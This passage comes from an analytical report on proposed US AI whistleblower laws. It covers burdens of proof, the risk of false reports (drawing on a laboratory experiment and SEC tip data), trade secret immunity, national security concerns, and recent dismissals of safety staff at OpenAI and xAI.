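Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than "more likely than not", so the rules favour workers more than ordinary employment law does. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about the same rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Supreme Court held that a worker does not have to prove the employer intended to retaliate. California divides the burden of proof in much the same way.

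An opportunist could pass the first step fairly easily. The Labor Department normally treats a dismissal soon after a report as enough for an initial showing, so a worker who expects to lose their job could send a warning first and then point to the timing. The worker would also have to show that the warning rested on a reasonable belief. A company that had recorded the worker's poor performance before the warning would have a good answer at the second and fourth steps. A company that keeps careless records is more exposed, even if its reasons for the dismissal were genuine.

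The aviation statute also lets the Labor Department make a worker pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees if it finds that the worker's complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith. That is a trivial sum for an AI engineer, and the penalty applies only to the complaint about retaliation, not to the original warning about a danger. Some false warnings carry a much stronger deterrent, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That penalty does not apply to a worker who lies only to a manager.

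### A dismissal with two explanations

OpenAI dismissed safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had spoken out against an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Altman had announced the previous October, according to TechSpot. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

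If S. 1792 had been in force and she had complained under it, she would first have needed to show that she reasonably believed the product posed a substantial and specific danger and that the company was failing to respond appropriately. Her child-safety concerns might have met that test, but a general view that the product was a bad idea would not. The short time between her objections and her dismissal would have helped her show that the objections contributed to the dismissal.

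OpenAI would then have had to produce evidence that only it holds, such as when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how the company had treated other executives after similar accusations. Sayidali and colleagues stress the difficulty of proof, but this would be smaller for a court that could see these documents, and the law would put the harder part of the proof on the company. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company might receive a genuine complaint about an executive and welcome the excuse to act on it. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI would have dismissed an executive who had faced the same complaint but had never objected to the product.

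OpenAI has not publicly accused Beiermeister, or the three safety researchers it dismissed later in the year, of inventing a danger. It said the researchers' firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

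A third dispute, brought by a former xAI engineer, has reached a California court. The engineer claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These disputes all concern retaliation, but they cannot show that false reports are rare in the industry, because a company that receives a baseless internal complaint has little reason to publicise it.

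### False reports in the laboratory

The best evidence that protection can encourage false complaints comes from an experiment at the University of Hamburg. Mechtenberg and colleagues had 600 people, nearly all students, play a game for money. The most important comparison is between two groups of 120, one that played without whistleblower protection and one that played with it.

In each of 30 rounds, players formed groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule to earn extra points at the bystander's expense. The employee then decided whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor could see whether there was a report but not whether it was true, and lost points by investigating an innocent employer. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

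In each round, a randomly chosen half of the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire. Without whistleblower protection, employers almost always dismissed them. With protection, employers could not dismiss anyone who had sent a report, so an unproductive employee could keep their job by accusing an innocent employer.

Many did, but true reports also became more common:

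| Outcome | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |

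The last row matters most for the purpose of these laws. As reports became less reliable, prosecutors acted on fewer of them. Multiplying the averages suggests that the chance that someone reported misconduct and the prosecutor then investigated was roughly 65% without protection and 60% with it. Employers did not behave better with protection either. Those with productive employees broke the rule in 42% of rounds without protection and 56% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

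Another version of the game protected employees only if an investigation confirmed their report. That rule produced far fewer false reports and less misconduct. As a law, however, it would leave workers who made honest mistakes unprotected, and someone who was fairly sure of a danger but couldn't prove it might keep quiet. A reasonable-belief test accepts some mistaken reports in order to avoid that.

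The percentages almost certainly overstate what would happen at an AI company. In the game, protection was absolute, while a real employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for a good reason unrelated to the report. Mechtenberg and colleagues also assumed that every false report would pass the reasonable-belief test, and players faced no penalty for lying. A real employee has to describe an actual model, test or decision, and investigators can check the story against the company's records. Engineers who can easily find another well-paid job also have less reason to file a false report to keep their current one.

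However, an investigation in the main versions of the game always revealed the truth. Finding out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon is much harder, and experts may still disagree after months of work. An unfounded warning about AI could therefore take up more of an investigator's time than a false accusation of theft. The experiment gives good reason to expect that protection will bring more unfounded reports as well as more true ones, but its figures can't be used to predict how many.

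### Real complaints and real whistleblowers

Federal statistics might seem to confirm the critics' fears. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite figures from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the part of the Labor Department that handles most federal retaliation complaints. The agency decided 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them. The other 44% include settled and withdrawn cases, so not all of them were victories for workers.

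But a dismissed complaint wasn't necessarily made in bad faith. A worker can lose by missing a deadline, by working for a company the statute doesn't cover (as in many early Sarbanes-Oxley cases), or by failing to prove that the company retaliated because of their warning, even if it did. The figures also concern complaints of retaliation, so they don't show whether the original warnings were true. A worker may have correctly warned about a dangerous product even if the company fired them for another reason.

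Evidence about motives is also hard to interpret. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. It found a moral motive in 26 cases (87%) and could not tell in the other four. It found a grudge in ten cases and none in eleven, with nine unclear, so between 33% and 63% of the whistleblowers held a grudge.

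At least six people must therefore have had both a moral motive and a grudge. This is evidence against the idea that lawmakers could sort good whistleblowers from bad ones by asking about their feelings. Retaliation can also create resentment, and at least 57% of the people in the sample suffered retaliation. A motive test would give companies an incentive to search a worker's messages for signs of anger instead of investigating the warning.

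The sample cannot show how common false reports are, because it contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded. Someone who invented a scandal would rarely be included. Measuring the share of false reports would require a sample drawn from all the reports an office received, including unsuccessful ones. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they selected for fame and success, but argue that the finding about moral motives may still hold more widely because a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found similar motives.

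The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, which gives some idea of the volume a popular reporting office can attract. That year, 47 people received awards. Tips that earn no award are not necessarily false, since a tip can be true but too vague, too late or already known to the agency. Some of the volume was plainly a nuisance, though, as the SEC said that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips. A few persistent people can therefore add more to the volume than any general dishonesty among employees. The SEC also pays for successful tips, which neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would do, so those laws would give people less reason to submit weak ones.

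### When do extra reports overwhelm investigators?

Beri and Baker think that the number of false reports matters much less than how often they succeed. If an office rarely punishes an innocent company, they argue, companies still have a reason to obey the law. But the Hamburg experiment shows that even an office that never punishes anyone wrongly can fail if it receives so many false reports that it ignores true ones.

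Some invented numbers show when this happens. Say that an agency receives 25 reports a year without protection, of which 20 are sound and 5 unfounded. Protection raises this to 80 reports, of which 40 are sound and 40 unfounded. The share of sound reports has dropped from 80% to 50%, but their number has doubled. If the agency can't tell the two kinds apart in advance and picks reports at random, the result depends on how many it can investigate:

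| Investigations the agency can afford | Sound reports it finds without protection | Sound reports it finds with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | About 12 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |

Protection makes the agency worse at finding real dangers if it can do only 25 investigations a year, and better if it can do more than 40. Quick screening can substitute for a larger budget. If a first look at the evidence allowed staff to discard 30 of the 40 unfounded reports, 50 reports would remain, 40 of them sound. The agency could then again find 20 real dangers with only 25 full investigations, and would find more than 20 if it could do more investigations.

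The SEC has struggled to handle the volume of tips it receives. Beri and Baker cite criticism that it has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year, which would mean at least 500 tips per person at the 2024 volume. SB 53's protection for danger reports is unlikely to bring in as many, because it covers only staff who work on safety at a few frontier developers. S. 1792 would cover workers at every business that uses AI, so it could bring in far more reports, but it provides no new office or money to investigate them. Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed AI whistleblower office, including a service that advises workers before they report. That service could stop some honest but unfounded complaints before they reached an investigator.

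## Would protection expose trade secrets or national security information?

Even a true report can do harm if it passes a company's secrets to the wrong people. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's most valuable secrets include its training methods and model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without having paid to develop it.

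LawAI supports whistleblower laws, but its *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the risks of a careless one. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring an employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. For example, if a tester warned the public by posting the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen, others could use those prompts to get the same explanation.

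No current law or bill would protect an engineer who takes model weights to a competitor. S. 1792 and SB 53 protect only reports to recipients they recognise, and a competitor is not one of them. Cases are harder when a worker needs to reveal a secret to prove a genuine warning. Safety test results, or a description of a weakness in the company's security, may be both the best evidence and a trade secret.

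### What trade secret law already allows

Congress dealt with part of this problem in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its immunity clause, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), shields people from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), sets three conditions for a disclosure outside court:

1. The person makes the disclosure in confidence, which rules out posting it online.
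2. The recipient is a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official. The information may reach the official indirectly.
3. The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The person need not prove the violation, but someone who also hopes to help a new employer fails this condition.

The immunity also covers documents that a person files in court under seal, which keeps them from the public. Workers who sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case if they file it under seal. Contractors and consultants qualify as well as employees. Companies' confidentiality agreements must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting violations. A company can still sue an employee it did not notify, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from them.

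In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal defends letting whistleblowers disclose trade secrets to lawyers and government officials. Both have their own duties of confidentiality, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already handle companies' secrets. If the government exposed a secret, its owner could sue for compensation. But Katyal notes that agencies may sometimes have discretion to release a trade secret in response to a freedom-of-information request.

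Workers who meet every condition are immune from claims under trade secret law, but the immunity doesn't stop their employer from firing them, so they also need a whistleblower statute to protect their jobs. The immunity doesn't mention claims for breach of a nondisclosure agreement, and it doesn't excuse unlawful ways of obtaining the material, such as breaking into someone's account.

### Warnings about dangers that break no law

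The third condition excludes warnings about lawful dangers, even those that whistleblower laws are meant to protect. Suppose tests show that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon, the company ignores the results, and no law requires it to act. S. 1792 is meant to stop the company from firing an evaluator who tells a federal agency. But the immunity doesn't apply, because the evaluator has no violation of law to report, so the company could sue over the disclosure. A court might treat the lawsuit itself as retaliation, but the bill doesn't settle that question. The immunity also doesn't cover the reports of lawful dangers that SB 53 protects.

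The gap is probably smaller in practice. The immunity covers suspected violations of any law, which Katyal suggests could include the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The evaluator could therefore report a company that assured customers its model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. The risk of prosecution is also low, because the federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. A civil lawsuit is more likely, and an engineer may not be able to afford the legal defense needed to win.

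S. 1792 adds another uncertainty because it forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that a disclosure which breaches trade secret law is not lawful, so a worker without the immunity also loses the bill's protection. On that reading, the bill would not protect many of the people it was meant to help, those who hold trade secrets as evidence of a danger that breaks no law. A worker could answer that "lawful" excludes only misconduct such as hacking, and that Congress would be unlikely to list an agency as a protected recipient and then treat a confidential report to it as unlawful. The worker's reading fits the bill's purpose better. The ban on waivers should also stop a company from relying on a nondisclosure agreement, but trade secret law applies even without a contract.

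The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the same phrase, and a dispute under that law shows that the phrase's meaning is unsettled. Matthew Vannoy ran the corporate credit card programme at the chemical company Celanese and complained about millions of dollars in undocumented expenses. He copied confidential files, moved some to a computer at home and gave company data to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The material included more than a thousand Social Security numbers. The Labor Department's review board sent the case back to a judge to decide, among other things, whether "the manner of the transfer" was protected, according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm. The board noted that Vannoy may have broken company policy but that nobody had charged him with a crime. It did not define lawful conduct, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out.

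In July 2013 the judge ruled for Vannoy and found that his copying was neither unlawful nor a valid reason to fire him. Employment lawyers at Orrick signalled their disapproval of the outcome in the title of their paper, *SOX Gone Wild*. The ruling suggests that breaking a company's rules doesn't by itself make a report unlawful. It gives weaker support to an AI worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, because Vannoy was reporting suspected violations of law and a federal programme invited such reports.

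Courts have been less forgiving of bulk copying. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. An evaluator who describes a failed test and tells investigators which files to request is therefore much safer legally than one who copies a whole drive. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by extending the trade secret immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger, which S. 1792 does not do.

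### Limits on where secrets can go

Colorado's failed House Bill 1212 took the opposite approach. The Colorado House Judiciary Committee's *House Committee of Reference Report* (2025) recommended the bill with an added clause that barred workers from disclosing a trade secret if sections 1831 to 1839 of the federal criminal code prohibited the disclosure. Those sections include the immunity in section 1833, so workers could still have given officials evidence of a suspected violation that contained trade secrets. It was less clear whether they could have disclosed trade secrets to reveal a danger that broke no law. The criminal offences in those sections require an intent that an honest whistleblower lacks, but the clause did not specify whether a disclosure counts as prohibited if it only exposes the worker to a civil lawsuit.

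The same amendment defined a reportable risk broadly, as a risk that a model could cause or materially enable death, injury or property damage. A worker whose manager ignored such a risk could have described it to the authorities, but might have had to leave out the evidence, which would have made the warning easier to ignore.

S. 1792 protects secrets by limiting who may receive them. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) note the fear that an overly broad law would let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors, and they think the bill's limits sensibly prevent this. A worker who gets no answer from a regulator can still try the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Each additional recipient makes it more likely that someone will listen, but also that the secret will leak. If every recipient ignores the warning, the worker must either stay silent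 or disclose without protection. Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposal on public disclosure for that situation, which the fourth demand of the 2024 letter also tried to address, though more loosely.

A single secure government office would give companies more assurance. LawAI proposes an office or hotline for reporting AI risks, and says that if companies fear for their trade secrets, lawmakers could limit protection to reports sent there. Federal laws on railroad and truck safety already require agencies to set up channels for reporting security problems. LawAI wants the new channel run by an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI information, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a candidate.

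An exclusive office also leaves a worker with no other protected recipient if it fails to act on a report. Its staff might reject the warning, lack the time to read it or come under political pressure to drop it, and the worker may not be able to tell which has happened. A deadline could reduce this problem without sending secrets to the press. If the office gave no adequate answer within, say, 90 days, the law could allow the worker to approach a named congressional committee that can store sensitive material. The EU directive has a similar deadline but lets the person go public after it passes.

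### The national security argument

A public leak could also help a foreign state. Publishing a company's training methods might save a rival government years of research, and describing the company's weak security could help that government's hackers. The bills would not excuse an employee who sold secrets abroad. Under the economic espionage law, anyone who knowingly passes on stolen trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison.

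Secrecy can hide a security problem too. Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives told staff in April but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the theft a threat to national security. They may have been right, but no outside authority had the chance to check.

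S. 1792 protects reports of security vulnerabilities as well as dangers. In a press release from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the bill would bring national security concerns to regulators before they led to preventable harm. This argument seems stronger than the fear of leaks, at least for confidential reports. A company that doesn't know about a vulnerability, or won't fix it, is already exposed to spies, and an official who hears about it can press the company to fix it. The bill would be safer if it also specified how agencies and congressional offices should store such reports, since a description of an unfixed vulnerability is useful to an attacker.

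Companies might respond to whistleblower protection by letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Katyal quotes a lawyer as saying that people "cannot disclose if they have no access to the information". Restricting access to model weights may be good, because it also makes theft harder. But it could be dangerous to restrict access to test results, because fewer people could notice that something had gone wrong.

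Most of an AI company's secrets are not classified, since the government generally classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, but companies that work for the military or intelligence agencies may also hold classified material. The U.S. Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to someone who is not entitled to receive it. S. 1792 has no clause on classified information, so a disclosure that broke the Espionage Act would not be a "lawful act", and the trade secret immunity would not apply because it covers only trade secret law. Even a recipient on the bill's list, such as a manager or a congressional aide, could lack the necessary security clearance. A worker whose report involved classified information would have to find a cleared official with authority to receive it, or describe the danger without the classified details.

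### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 involved both a security warning and an alleged leak. He worked on the superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He shared it with a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said this made leaders unhappy, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

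The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to human-level AI, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. When he and others pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this sensitive because the company had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. He also said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

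OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was leaking, as Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him over the security memo. He said it also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to his conversations about policy with outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star. She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

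If S. 1792 had been law, the memo would have had a good chance of protection. Weak defences around model weights fit the bill's definition of a security vulnerability, and Aschenbrenner would only have needed to reasonably believe that the weakness existed. The bill would have covered sharing the memo with his supervisor and any leaders with power to fix the problem, but not with colleagues who lacked that power.

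The board members are harder to classify. A director can act on a warning, but the bill requires an internal recipient to be "working for the employer", and a court would have to decide whether an outside director meets that requirement. A nonprofit's board then controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit may not have been Aschenbrenner's legal employer. A court might well interpret the phrase broadly, because it would be strange to protect a warning to a middle manager but not one to the people who oversee the chief executive. The court would also have to decide whether the formal warning he received was serious enough to count as retaliation.

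The bill would not have protected the document that went to the outside researchers, however harmless it was, because private researchers are not on the list. The same applies to his policy conversations with outsiders. The trade secret immunity would not have covered the document either, since he was not reporting a suspected violation to an official or a lawyer. If the planning dates were already public, they were not a trade secret and a lawsuit over them posed little risk to him, but OpenAI could still have dismissed him.

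If the memo was protected and the document was not, the outcome would have depended on the rules of proof. If the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the document and its other complaints alone. That defence would probably fail if he could prove that the company told him he would have received only a warning had it not been for the memo. The public record contains his account of that conversation and OpenAI's denial that his concerns led to his departure, but no document that shows which is correct.

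OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026 again raised the problem of outside safety contacts. In both this dispute and Aschenbrenner's, the employees' best defence against a trade secret claim would be that OpenAI had permitted the contact, because sharing a secret with its owner's consent does not breach a duty of secrecy. Consent is hard to prove when a company relies on custom, as Aschenbrenner said OpenAI did, or writes its rules as it goes along, as the three researchers said.
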